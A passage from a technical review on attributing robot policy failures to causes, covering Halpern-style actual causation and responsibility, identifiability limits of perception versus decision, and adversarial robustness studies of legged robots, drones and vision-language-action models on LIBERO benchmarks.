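where N is the smallest number of other changes needed. For the 2015 definition, the equivalent is 1/k, where k is the smallest possible value of |X| + |W|, the number of variables changed plus the number frozen. Suzy's throw has responsibility 1/2, since one variable changes and one stays frozen. An event that belongs to no actual cause has responsibility 0.

These numbers are not shares of the blame, since the numbers for the eleven votes add up to 11/6, which is more than 1. They don't measure the size of a contribution either. Halpern describes two companies that kill the fish in a river by polluting it, A with 100 kg and B with 60 kg. The verdict on each company depends on how much pollutant was enough to kill the fish.

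| Amount that kills the fish | Actual cause | Responsibility of A | Responsibility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company separately | 1 | 1 |
| 80 kg | Company A | 1 | 0 |
| 50 kg | Both companies together | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The same pattern would hold for a robot that falls when the sum of a sensor error and a motor error exceeds some limit. The larger error has a higher responsibility than the smaller one only when the limit lies between their sizes.

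Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility he should have expected to bear.

### A robot that drives toward a person

*From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) applies these definitions to robot policies. Halpern's definition assumes that no variable influences itself, which rules out feedback. Ko therefore unrolls the control loop in time and treats each component at each time step as a separate variable. The method needs a deterministic simulator that can replay the incident exactly.

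Ko's example is a toy robot that drives at 1 m/s toward a person 2 m away. The incident is that the robot comes within 0.3 m of the person. Three components of the policy set its acceleration a:

a = −2h(1 − s) + g, with g = 4 · max(0, 1 − v)

The hazard signal h equals 1 when the policy detects a person, and it triggers braking at 2 m/s². The suppressor s blocks this braking while a task is active. Here it is always on (s = 1). The drive g accelerates the robot whenever its speed v drops below 1 m/s. In the original run the robot never slows down, so the drive stays idle.

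| Change to the run | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Breach at 1.7 s |
| Suppressor off for the first time step | Breach 0.1 s later |
| Suppressor off at every step | Breach at 3.3 s |
| Suppressor off at every step, drive frozen at 0 | No breach |

Switching the suppressor off for one step slows the robot to 0.8 m/s, but the drive soon restores its speed, and the robot travels only about 5 cm less. If the suppressor is off for the whole run, the brakes and the drive balance when 4(1 − v) = 2, so the robot settles at 0.5 m/s and still reaches the person. The suppressor therefore fails the but-for test in both cases.

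The drive is the backup. It was idle in the original run, so Halpern's definition lets the investigator freeze it at zero. The brakes then stop the robot within about 25 cm. The suppressor is an actual cause with responsibility 1/2, because the investigator changes one component and freezes another. Ko counts each component once, regardless of the number of time steps, because otherwise its responsibility would depend on how often the controller runs.

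The hazard signal is not a cause, because the suppressor blocked it anyway. The drive did nothing in the incident and is not a cause either. But if an engineer repairs only the suppressor, the robot will still drive into the safety zone, which Ko calls a persistent fault. The repair therefore has to include the drive.

### Ko's conditions for a well-posed question

Ko describes any investigation into the cause of a single failure by four choices: the components to change (X), their new values (x′), the components to freeze (W), and the result to look at (Y). The investigation is well posed if each choice meets its own condition.

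| Condition | Requirement | Risk if the question does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal scope | X may include components at any time step | Missing faults that build up over several steps |
| Realizability | Some history of observations could produce x′ | Averting the failure only by pushing the policy into an unnatural state |
| Searched contingency | The investigator searches for W afresh in each incident | Missing causes that have backups |
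| Rollout outcome | Y is the failure itself, judged on the complete rerun | Missing effects that pass through the environment |

Ko then reviews six families of methods for interpreting neural networks and finds that none meets all four conditions. The methods give conflicting answers when applied to the toy robot. Probing, which reads concepts from a network's internal activity, shows that the policy detected the person but not why it failed to brake. Masking the person in the camera image has no effect, because the suppressor blocks the braking either way. Activation patching, which replaces some internal activity with activity from another run, changes the immediate acceleration by 2 m/s² when applied to the suppressor for one step. This could be mistaken for a successful diagnosis, but the full rerun ends in a breach. Feature steering, which turns an internal signal up or down, can lower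 the suppressor by α at every step, but the robot settles at a speed of 1 − α/2. Since α cannot exceed 1, the robot never goes slower than 0.5 m/s.

Ko blames the questions investigators ask more than their tools. That seems fair, since freezing a component at its recorded value is a form of patching, and an investigator can patch over a whole rollout. Searching for W is hard in practice because n candidate components give 2ⁿ possible sets, and a real policy may have millions of internal features. Ko suggests shortlisting likely backups first.

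A more serious weakness, which Ko concedes, is that the decisive rerun contains a slow robot whose drive stays idle, a combination this policy never produces because the drive always responds to low speed. The realizability condition doesn't exclude this case because it covers only the changed value x′, not the frozen components. Halpern's original example has the same problem, since Billy throws with perfect aim and nothing gets in the way, but his rock still doesn't hit. Chockler and Halpern mention a stricter definition that excludes such unreasonable combinations, but under it Suzy's throw and Ko's suppressor might no longer count as causes. Freezing a backup can reveal which mechanism was at work in the original run, but it doesn't predict how a repaired robot would behave. Ko accepts that a verdict weakens as the counterfactual moves further from what actually happened.

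Ko has not tested the approach on a real policy. The toy robot also has an advantage over trained networks because its designer gave each component a name and a function.

### Where perception ends in an end-to-end policy

Suppose a policy first turns an image x into an internal description f(x), and then turns the description into an action g(f(x)). It is natural to call f perception and g decision. But for any invertible function h,

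g(f(x)) = g(h⁻¹(h(f(x))))

so h(f(x)) could equally be the perception part, with g(h⁻¹(·)) as the decision part. The action is the same for every image. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) makes the same argument about models that generate data from hidden factors.

The same behavior can support two different diagnoses. Suppose a robot should brake 2 m from an obstacle but brakes at 1 m. It may perceive distance correctly but have a decision rule with a threshold of 1 m, or it may overestimate every distance by 1 m and apply the correct threshold of 2 m. The distance estimates in these two descriptions are related by h(d) = d + 1. No experiment that only varies images and records actions can distinguish the two, however many perturbations it includes.

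The ambiguity does not come from the complexity of neural networks. Alazard (2012), in *Control design and gain-scheduling using observer-based structures*, shows that an ordinary linear controller can often be split into a state estimator and a feedback rule in several ways. Take the robot on a rail again, now in continuous time, with the command u setting its speed. An estimator with gain K_f keeps an estimate x̂ of the position and corrects it with the sensor reading y. A feedback rule with gain K_c acts on the estimate:

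dx̂/dt = u + K_f(y − x̂), with u = −K_c·x̂

Eliminating x̂ gives the behaviour seen from outside:

du/dt = −(K_c + K_f)u − K_c·K_f·y

The commands depend on the gains only through their sum and product. A cautious feedback rule with a fast estimator (K_c = 1, K_f = 2) therefore produces exactly the same commands as an aggressive rule with a slow estimator (K_c = 2, K_f = 1), so an engineer cannot tell from the commands whether the estimator is too slow. Alazard recommends choosing the split with the faster estimator, here the first, which is a sensible engineering convention but is not derived from the data.

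Looking inside a network does not always identify a single explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute a simple logical function, exclusive or. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They tested two algorithms, and each matched the network's internal activity perfectly in several places.

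*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. Researchers often test whether a network follows an algorithm by transplanting internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This requires a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. If the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In experiments, even language models with random weights scored 100% on such a test. The result no longer holds if the map has to be linear, and in one experiment linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. Restricting the map can therefore make the test informative again, but only if the network encodes information in the way the restriction assumes.

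Another remedy is to collect data under different conditions. According to *Beyond identifiability* (2026), hidden variables that cannot be recovered from ordinary data can become recoverable with data from environments where those variables were changed by intervention. An experimenter might change the lighting in some runs and the robot's goal in others, then look for internal activity that responds to one change but not the other. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) notes that such methods sometimes recover only blocks of variables, each up to an invertible function. That could be enough to locate the part of the network that handles distance, but it would not show whether that part represents d or d + 1, because the two differ by an invertible function.

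Settling this requires a standard for what the internal quantity is supposed to mean. In a modular system, the interface provides that standard. If the documentation specifies that a module outputs distance in metres, an engineer can measure the distance and show that the module's output is wrong. An end-to-end policy has no such specification for its internal quantities unless its designers train it to output distance at a particular point.

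Sometimes it makes no practical difference whether the failure is blamed on perception or on the decision rule. If only the braking rule uses the distance, subtracting 1 m from the perceived distance and raising the braking threshold by 1 m produce the same repaired policy. But if the robot also uses the distance to reach for objects, and reaches 1 m too far, a single perception error explains both problems, while blaming the decision rules requires two separate errors that happen to match. The perception error is then the simpler explanation, though that does not prove it is the correct one.

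### A single incident and a general weakness

Philosophers distinguish general causation ("smoking causes cancer") from actual causation, which concerns particular events ("his smoking caused his cancer"). Most perturbation studies measure general causation, usually as success rates over many runs. Explaining a single failure requires identifying its actual cause, which these rates do not determine.

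Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much the rates do reveal. They define the probability of necessity, PN, as the chance that a failure would not have occurred without a factor, given that both the factor and the failure occurred. Let p be the failure rate with the factor and q the rate without it. If the experimenter assigns the factor at random, then

max(0, p − q)/p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p

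Nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. Suppose the factor is noise in the camera image.

| Failure rate with noise | Failure rate without noise | Chance that the noise was necessary in a given failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 67% to 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 33% to 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |

In the last row, the noise seems to have no effect. It may be harmless, or it may cause every failure that occurs with it and prevent an equal number that would have occurred without it. If a disturbance never prevents a failure, PN equals the lower bound. That assumption is not always safe, because on the rail one bias cancelled another.

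In simulation, the investigator can avoid the bounds by rerunning the same failure without the noise, provided the simulator repeats itself exactly. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) ran one policy twice on the same 24 simulated episodes. The policy succeeded in 15 the first time and 14 the second, which Jia attributes to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor. Exact repetition is even harder with a physical robot.

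Jia compressed a manipulation policy from 12 layers to 8. The smaller policy passed its offline checks, but it never carried the object to its target in 72 attempts, whereas the original succeeded in 40. It tended to command too little upward movement, but limiting this error in the commands did not restore success. When Jia replaced half of the training data with successful runs of the original policy, the smaller one matched the original on held-out episodes, with 18 successes out of 36 against the original's 17. This is good evidence for the general claim that the new data fixed the policy's weakness, but it doesn't identify the component that caused any particular failure. The failed correction shows that the upward-movement error was not the only defect, but that error could still have caused failures, with another defect causing them once the error was limited.

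Some methods use individual failures to score a controller's overall robustness. In *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020) trained a network to find the smallest realistic change to a camera image that would let a robot succeed. They compared controllers by the size of this change and treated a smaller change as a sign of greater robustness. In one of their tasks, a robot's gripper moves from object to object but stops if the next object is too far away. Changing the image to show the objects closer together would let the gripper continue, even though the camera was working properly and the limit was part of the controller.

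Adversarial tests usually start with successful runs and add a disturbance to make them fail, so they come closer to measuring what Tian and Pearl call the probability of sufficiency, the chance that a factor would have produced a failure in a run that went well without it. In the surgical robot tests by Jin and colleagues, optimised image perturbations reduced every policy's success rate to zero, so the perturbations were probably sufficient for those policies. Suppose one of these robots later drops the foam during normal use. The optimised perturbation was not present, so under Halpern's first condition it cannot have caused the failure. To link the failure to the test result, an investigator would have to show that something in that run, such as a reflection on the lens, triggered the same weakness.

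## Experiments on walking robots with a trained adversary

Walking is a convenient subject for adversarial tests because a fall is an unmistakable failure and engineers can simulate thousands of falls without breaking anything. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) multiplied each joint's torque command in two simulated robots by a fixed factor 1 + δ, with δ between −ε and ε for a chosen limit ε. They searched for the factors that most reduced the robot's reward, the score its policy had learned to maximise. Their best search method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidate attacks, combines them into new ones, and retains those that reduce the reward more.

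For Ant, a four-legged robot, the reward dropped sharply once the budget reached 30%. With a budget of 50%, most of the surviving candidates attacked the hip and ankle of the leg the robot relied on most. They raised the torque there, which pushed the body up too hard and tended to tip it over. The policy had learned a gait that depended heavily on one leg, and another policy might have spread the load. Nothing was wrong with the simulated motors, though an engineer might take this result as a sign that the motors in that leg were weak.

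For Humanoid, a two-legged robot with 17 joints, no budget up to 50% made any difference. Otomo and colleagues conclude that this robot is robust, perhaps because it fell so often in training that it learned to avoid falling. The search may also have been too weak, since differential evolution did about as well as random guessing on this robot.

### How the adversary learns to make a robot fall

Shi and colleagues objected that extreme torque failures are uncommon in practice and that nobody had checked the Ant results on a real robot. Their 2024 study used two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simpler one is a small network that receives only commands and readings of the robot's own body, so the robot walks blind. The other also uses a terrain scan and a memory of past readings, and it helped team CERBERUS win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition.

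The adversary is a second neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It tries disturbances in simulation, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher. Every 0.02 seconds it receives the same observations as the walking policy and outputs a new disturbance. It could disturb the DARPA policy through three channels.

| Channel | What the adversary controls | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | The speed and turning rate that the robot should follow | ±0.5 m/s forward and sideways, ±0.5 rad/s turning |
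| Estimated orientation | Errors in the tilt and heading that the state estimator reports | ±3° |
| Foot forces | Pushes on the feet, which imitate stumbling and slipping | ±15 N |

Shi and colleagues set these limits by hand, based on experience with robots in the field. They also limited the change per step to a tenth of the maximum, so a false tilt takes at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

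The adversary learns to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ(−alive + aux)] − λ·‖θ₁‖·‖θ₂‖·…

The term "alive" is 1 as long as the robot has not failed, so every step that the robot survives costs the adversary a point. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The auxiliary reward is

aux = c₁·g + c₂·(ωₓ² + ω_y²) + c₃·Σ max(0, |τⱼ|/limitⱼ − 1)

Here g rises as the body tips over, the ω terms measure how fast it rocks, and the last term counts joint torques τ above their limits. An untrained adversary rarely makes a good robot fall, so rewarding only falls would give it little to learn from. The auxiliary terms also reward it for disturbances that don't cause a fall. Training took 240 iterations with all the auxiliary terms, 720 without the torque term, and 650 without the tilt and rocking terms.

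The last part of the objective is a smoothness penalty on the product of the ‖θ‖ terms. Without it, the adversary jumps back and forth between the largest positive and negative disturbance, which real estimation errors do not do. Each ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights in one layer of the adversary's network, and their product limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. For example, if two layers have sizes 2 and 3, the output can change by at most six times as much as the input.

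### Why negating the robot's reward failed

As an alternative, Shi and colleagues gave the adversary the negative of the robot's own reward, which made the contest a zero-sum game. With this reward, the adversary did not make the robot fall.

A walking policy's reward mostly measures how well the robot walks, such as whether it keeps to the commanded speed and avoids wasteful torques. Clumsy walking is penalized, but a fall earns zero. The adversary receives the negative of this reward, so it scores more if the robot keeps limping than if it falls. For example, if a limping robot receives −1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the adversary's return is 100 when the robot limps indefinitely and 0 when it falls immediately.

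| Adversary's reward | Robot limps on forever | Robot falls after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Negative of the robot's reward | +100 | +39.5 |
| −1 for every step survived | −100 | −39.5 |

The adversary scores higher in the first row if the robot never falls, and in the second if the robot falls early. Using the auxiliary reward alone, without the penalty for each step survived, also failed, probably for a similar reason. A robot that rocks without falling keeps adding to the adversary's score.

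Training the adversary on the negative of the robot's reward can work with a different reward. Otomo and colleagues' robots received a fixed bonus for every step, so they lost all later bonuses if a fall ended the run. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also used the negated reward, against a simulated quadruped that earned points for forward speed and lost a few for torque. A robot on the ground makes no progress, so making it fall is nearly the same goal as minimising its reward.

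The adversary's reward also determines which weakness it finds. Shi and colleagues changed the weights of the reward's auxiliary terms and obtained one adversary that made the robot's body hit its own front leg and another that pushed a knee motor past its torque limit. Perturbing a channel may contribute to these failures even if it does not upset the robot's balance.

### Random pushes and human volunteers

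Shi and colleagues used the simpler policy to compare the trained adversary with four standard tests. The simulated robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while horizontal forces of up to 100 N along each axis pushed its body. The standard tests were a constant push in a random direction, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes in random directions that changed at the same rate, and a single push lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The trained adversary, using the same range of forces, made the robot fall every time.

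If a robot doesn't fall in 1,000 trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that the kind of pushes tested cause a fall less than 0.3% of the time, but some sequences of pushes could still make it fall.

The team then asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the same policy. Each had five minutes with a pair of joysticks, which controlled the pushing force and overrode the robot's sideways and turning commands. Three of them made the robot fall, taking 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary took 1.38 seconds on average, even though the team hid the joint readings from it and let it change its output only five times a second. The adversary had trained in simulation beforehand, so the contest shows only that the weakness is hard to find by hand in a few minutes. An expert with a week to practice might do much better.

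The adversary's advantage comes from the order and timing of its pushes. It chooses about seven pushes in 1.38 seconds. If, for example, each push had to point into the right quarter of the compass, random pushes would get all seven right about once in 4⁷ = 16,384 attempts.

### Domain randomization and its limits

The same problem affects training. Developers usually prepare a policy for the real world by randomly varying friction, sensor noise, pushes and other conditions in simulation, a method called domain randomization. A policy trained this way gets plenty of practice with typical disturbances but may never meet a rare, harmful sequence of them.

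Shi and colleagues trained a policy with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, but the robot still fell when an adversary limited to 100 N attacked it. Training with random forces helped the policy withstand larger forces than one trained without them, and further training against the adversary helped more.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025). They gave the random disturbances and the adversary the same channels and budgets, so only the choice of disturbance differed.

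| Training method | Success under random disturbances | Success against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Against random disturbances, the second and third policies look almost equally good. Only the adversary reveals the difference between them.

This adversary also chooses when to attack and is penalized for each attack. In one simulated run it left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked as the robot began to climb stairs. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two simulated quadrupeds, where the most damaging observation errors came and went in a regular rhythm, possibly in time with the robot's steps. If so, the weakness depends on the moment in the stride as well as on the sensor, and a test that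 averages over the whole run could miss it.

### Three degrees of false tilt on a real robot

For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues again used the DARPA policy. They used only the command and orientation channels, because they could not accurately reproduce the simulated foot forces in reality. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground both in simulation and in the laboratory, where an emergency stop activated before the real robot hit the floor. When the team scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, neither the simulated robot nor the real one fell.

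To check whether 3° is realistic, the team compared the state estimator's output with motion-capture measurements. The estimator's error peaked at almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, and such errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. The 3° budget is therefore about as large as the errors that occur in ordinary use.

A 3° estimator error does not necessarily make the robot fall, because in normal use errors are not timed to do the most damage and do not arrive together with hostile commands. The policy rarely failed in the field. However, the 2° result came from scaling down an attack designed for 3°, which is a weaker test than training a new adversary with a budget of 2°, so the robot's real limit may be lower than the result suggests.

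Controllers that do not use neural networks can have this kind of weakness too. In simulation, an adversary with the same two channels and budgets defeated a model predictive controller on another quadruped, the Unitree A1. This type of controller calculates movements from an explicit physical model of the robot.

### Which channels were enough

Shi and colleagues also trained a separate adversary for each combination of the three channels. This experiment is the most relevant in their study to finding which part of the controller causes its failures.

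| Channels that the adversary controls | Does the robot fall? |
|---|---|
| Commands | No |
| Orientation | No |
| Foot forces | No |
| Commands and orientation | Yes |
| Commands and foot forces | Yes |
| Orientation and foot forces | Yes |
| All three | Yes |

An engineer who disturbed one channel at a time would conclude that none of them matters, as with the motors of the spinning satellite. Disturbing all but one of the three channels suggests the same thing, because the robot still falls whichever one is left out. Both tests give every channel a score of zero, although disturbing the channels together makes the robot fall.

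The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this problem. Switch the channels on one after another, and credit the fall to the channel whose arrival first makes it possible. Then average over all the orders in which the channels could arrive:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(earlier channels and i) − v(earlier channels)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, and v is 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it does not. Three channels have six possible orders. In each order, the second channel raises v from 0 to 1, and the first and third leave it unchanged. Every channel comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of one third.

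The shares are exact, but they depend on table entries that are not equally reliable. A "yes" is firm, but a "no" only means that the search failed within a hand-set budget. The shares also depend on which channels are included. Shi and colleagues left out the joint encoders, which measure the joint angles, because they considered the errors of modern encoders negligible. They also did not perturb the terrain scan, though they concede that it is probably vulnerable.

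The shares for some hypothetical changes show how sensitive the division is.

| Case | Commands | Orientation | Foot forces | Joint encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results as reported | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | not tested |
| Orientation errors alone turn out to be enough | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | not tested |
| A smaller command budget makes commands harmless | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | not tested |
| A fourth channel, encoder errors, is enough by itself | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

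In the last row the shares of the original three channels fall by half, although nothing about those channels has changed.

Even a perfect state estimator would not protect this robot within the budgets tested, because hostile commands and foot forces together are enough to make it fall. Removing only the hostile commands or only the foot forces would not protect it either. These conclusions rest only on successful attacks, so a better search could not overturn them. The claim that protecting any two channels would be sufficient is weaker, because it relies on searches that failed to find an attack.

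Of the three channels, only the orientation errors correspond to a part of the controller, the state estimator. Commands come from a user or a navigation program, and foot forces come from the ground, so the equal shares do not mean that three parts of the robot are equally to blame. The walking policy has to cope with all three channels, and a designer could reasonably hold it responsible in every row. Because each combination had its own adversary, the results describe a general weakness of the controller and do not identify the cause of any particular fall.

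### Retraining the policy against the adversary

Shi and colleagues repaired the policy and left the estimator unchanged. They fine-tuned the policy, which means they resumed its training from the existing weights. A simulated robot had a 5% probability of facing the trained adversary, with all three channels, instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept this probability low because robots that fall too often in training can become overcautious.

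The team then trained new adversaries against the repaired policy. These adversaries failed using orientation errors of up to 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator also disturbed the robot. The repaired policy also stayed upright on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance.

Ordinary performance declined only slightly, if at all. On four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by −0.006 to +0.008 m/s, and the average joint torque by −1.76 to +0.42 Nm. Shi and colleagues consider the change in tracking error insignificant.

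A smaller experiment with the blind policy shows that a repaired policy may still have weaknesses. The first adversary could push the robot only toward one side. After fine-tuning the policy against this adversary, the team trained a second one that could push toward either side. The second adversary made the robot fall mainly by pushing it in the direction the first could not.

The repair gives some evidence about which part was responsible for the failures. Changing only the policy was enough to withstand errors that entered through the state estimate, so the estimator did not have to improve. But a better estimator might also have defeated some of the attacks, and the team did not test one. The team also did not use the comparison of channels to choose its repair, so the study does not show whether such a comparison leads to better repairs.

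Adversarial training also helped the humanoid in the real world. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested two policies 20 times on each of five terrains (slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass). The policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts, and the one trained against the adversary succeeded in 90. Because the adversary always disturbed the robot's sensor readings, terrain map, actions, feedback gains and joint torques together, we can't tell from the improvement which of these channels had been the weak one.

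### Faults in single sensors

No single channel was enough to cause failure in Shi and colleagues' tests, but one sensor can be enough if its errors are larger. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, injected constant faults into a walking policy on a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped. A bias of 0.3 rad/s in the gyroscope's turning rate, about 17° per second, prevented proper walking in all 16 runs. With an offset of 0.3 in one thigh encoder, only 3 of 16 runs succeeded. If the offset is in radians, it is also about 17°, far larger than anything a healthy encoder would produce. Shi and colleagues' reason for leaving out the encoders applies only to working sensors.

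The two studies also define failure differently. Ziegler and colleagues count a robot as walking only if it completes 20 seconds and keeps its average speed close to the commanded speed in both horizontal directions. In their main set of 640 runs without repair, 373 robots stayed up but only 259 counted as walking. Shi and colleagues would not have counted the other 114 robots that stayed up as falls.

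The team had injected the faults itself, so it could check whether a diagnosis was right. Its method fits a simple model to the policy's outputs. The model splits each joint command into a regular gait and a correction, and splits the correction into contributions from individual sensors. When a correction is unusual for that point in the stride, the method tallies which sensors pushed it in the unusual direction.

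| Method of diagnosis | Correct sensor named, out of 37 faults |
|---|---|
| Sensor with the most unusual reading | 8 |
| Contributions in the simple model | 27 |
| Sensitivity of the policy itself, which requires access to its network | 33 |

The first method's poor result is to be expected in a closed loop, because a faulty sensor changes how the robot moves, which makes the readings of healthy sensors unusual too. The 27 correct answers somewhat overstate the accuracy of the team's method, since the team picked ten of the faults partly because the method did well on them in early trials. It was right on 19 of the other 27 faults. On two other robots, it named the right sensor for 6 of 13 faults and 8 of 13 faults. All the candidates are sensors and only one is faulty at a time, so the method cannot trace a failure to the policy or to a combination like those that made ANYmal fall.

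Another way to compare parts is to remove some of the adjustments a policy can make. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) adds a learned policy to a conventional quadruped controller. The policy adjusts the body's motion, contact forces, foot placement and gait timing. In simulations with pushes from six directions, average survival was 77.29%, compared with 50.35% for a conventional reference controller. Removing adjustments during training showed that control over foot placement contributed most. This measures how much an adjustment helps the robot recover, which may differ from how much harm perturbing it can cause. Removing one adjustment at a time can also understate the importance of adjustments that can compensate for one another.

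### Drones and errors in a different place

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that robust policies remain vulnerable partly because their designers prepare them for one type of disruption. Its benchmark has more than 60 simulated tasks and lets experimenters disturb observations, actions and the environment separately or together.

A drone policy trained against errors in one sensor can still fail when another sensor is corrupted. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, trained a policy for a simulated quadcopter against an adversary that corrupted only its GPS position. When they corrupted the gyroscope instead, the drone completed none of its missions. A policy trained only on gyroscope errors completed 5% of missions under GPS errors. This may be partly because the GPS errors drifted slowly while the gyroscope errors oscillated. Their own system, also called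 ARMOR, builds an internal summary of recent readings that is less sensitive to such errors. It completed 60% of missions in the first test and 70% in the second.

In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) disturbed the controller's output rather than its input, corrupting a simulated drone's commands after the policy had produced them. Their system adds a small network between the policy and the motors that is meant to restore the original commands.

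| Corrupted command | Largest error | Missions completed, ordinary policy | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | ±4 | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | ±1 | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust | ±5 | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain (overall speed) | ±15 | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | ±1 each | 0% | 0% | 67% |

These numbers can't be used to rank the four commands by importance, because the budgets differ by a factor of up to 15, the attacks last for different times, and a unit of roll is not comparable to a unit of thrust. Roll errors of the size in the last row already caused most missions to fail on their own. Adding errors in the other three commands, each smaller than in its separate test, made the remaining missions fail too.

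ARMOR did only slightly better than an ordinary policy, although Salehi and Pattabiraman had trained it with corrupted commands too. On ANYmal, a retrained policy compensated for errors that entered elsewhere. On the drone, the repair that worked best included a new component after the policy, close to where the errors entered. This component corrects commands before they reach the motors, and the team did not test it against faults in the motors themselves.

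## Experiments on vision-language-action models, one input or output at a time

The drone experiments could not rank the four commands by importance because the commands' perturbation budgets were not comparable. The same problem affects a larger body of work on robot arms controlled by VLA models. Three benchmarks disturb these models one input or output at a time, and their results differ on which is weakest.

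All three use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its four standard suites have ten tasks each. Good models now complete more than 90% of these tasks without disturbances, so researchers add disturbances and measure how often the models still succeed.

### Three benchmarks with three answers

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) applied 17 disturbances: five to the robot's actions, six to its camera images, three to the environment and three to the instruction. It tested OpenVLA, which outputs actions as discrete tokens, as a language model outputs words; π0, which gradually turns random noise into a continuous movement; and π0-FAST, a token-based relative of π0. The models were most vulnerable to disturbances of their actions. Noise of 0.05 in the commands, or 2.5% of the permitted range, cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 0.1 cut it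 to zero.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to how the models learn. A VLA model imitates recordings of successful runs, so a single wrong movement can put the robot in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it makes further errors. In theory, the total error can grow with the square of the run's length, whereas it grows only in proportion to the length for a policy that practises in a simulator and learns to recover. Lee and colleagues had expected attacks on actions to be relatively hard because the policy can steer back, but their policies had learned by practising.

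Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, came to a different ranking. They ran 93,800 rollouts of seven models with 22 disturbances, each at three strengths, and treated proprioception as a separate channel. They compared the models by relative robustness (RR):

RR = success rate under disturbance / success rate without it

Averaged over the seven models, actions had a higher RR than images, instructions or proprioception.

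| Channel disturbed | RR of π0, from Guo and colleagues' success rates | Mean RR of seven models, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 46% | 60.8% |
| Camera images | 65% | 55.4% |
| Proprioception | not tested | 54.0% |
| Instructions | 84% | 56.4% |
| Environment | 78% | 73.8% |

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The average success rate fell by 62 percentage points when the camera was moved, by 60 when the arm started in a different pose, and by 40 when noise was added to the images. It fell by between 23 and 30 points for each of the other four changes, which were new lighting, object layouts, instructions and backgrounds.

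These results don't contradict either ranking of actions, because Fei and colleagues didn't disturb actions. Their changes to the starting pose also differ from the proprioception errors in the table, because the robot's joint readings remained correct while the arm was in an unfamiliar position. A failure suggests that the policy had not learned what to do from that position.

### Why the rankings disagree

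Chen and colleagues included delayed commands in their ranking of actions, unlike Guo and colleagues. This makes the disagreement between the two rankings more puzzling, because delay was the most damaging of the three action disturbances in LIBERO-MOR. Models had a mean RR of 47.7% with delayed commands, about 64% with noisy ones and 70.2% with dropped ones. If delay had been the only action disturbance in the benchmark, actions would have been its weakest channel.

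π0 succeeded in 23.0% of trials when Guo and colleagues added a constant offset of 0.03 to every component of its commands, and in 63.5% when they instead added random noise of up to 0.04 in either direction. The offset does more harm because it pushes the arm the same way at every step, like the actuator bias on the rail, while random errors partly cancel over many steps. They also gave each component a 5% chance of jumping to an extreme value, which corrupts about 30% of commands because each command has seven components. In LIBERO-MOR, by contrast, a dropped command becomes a zero command, which probably just makes the arm pause.

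*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 17 policies, shows that results for a single channel can depend heavily on the choice of disturbance. Fifteen policies succeeded at most 5% of the time when an execution fault followed the same rule throughout the run, but 15 succeeded at least 70% of the time when execution faults appeared during the run. Testing only one of these kinds of fault could make execution look like either the weakest channel or one of the strongest.

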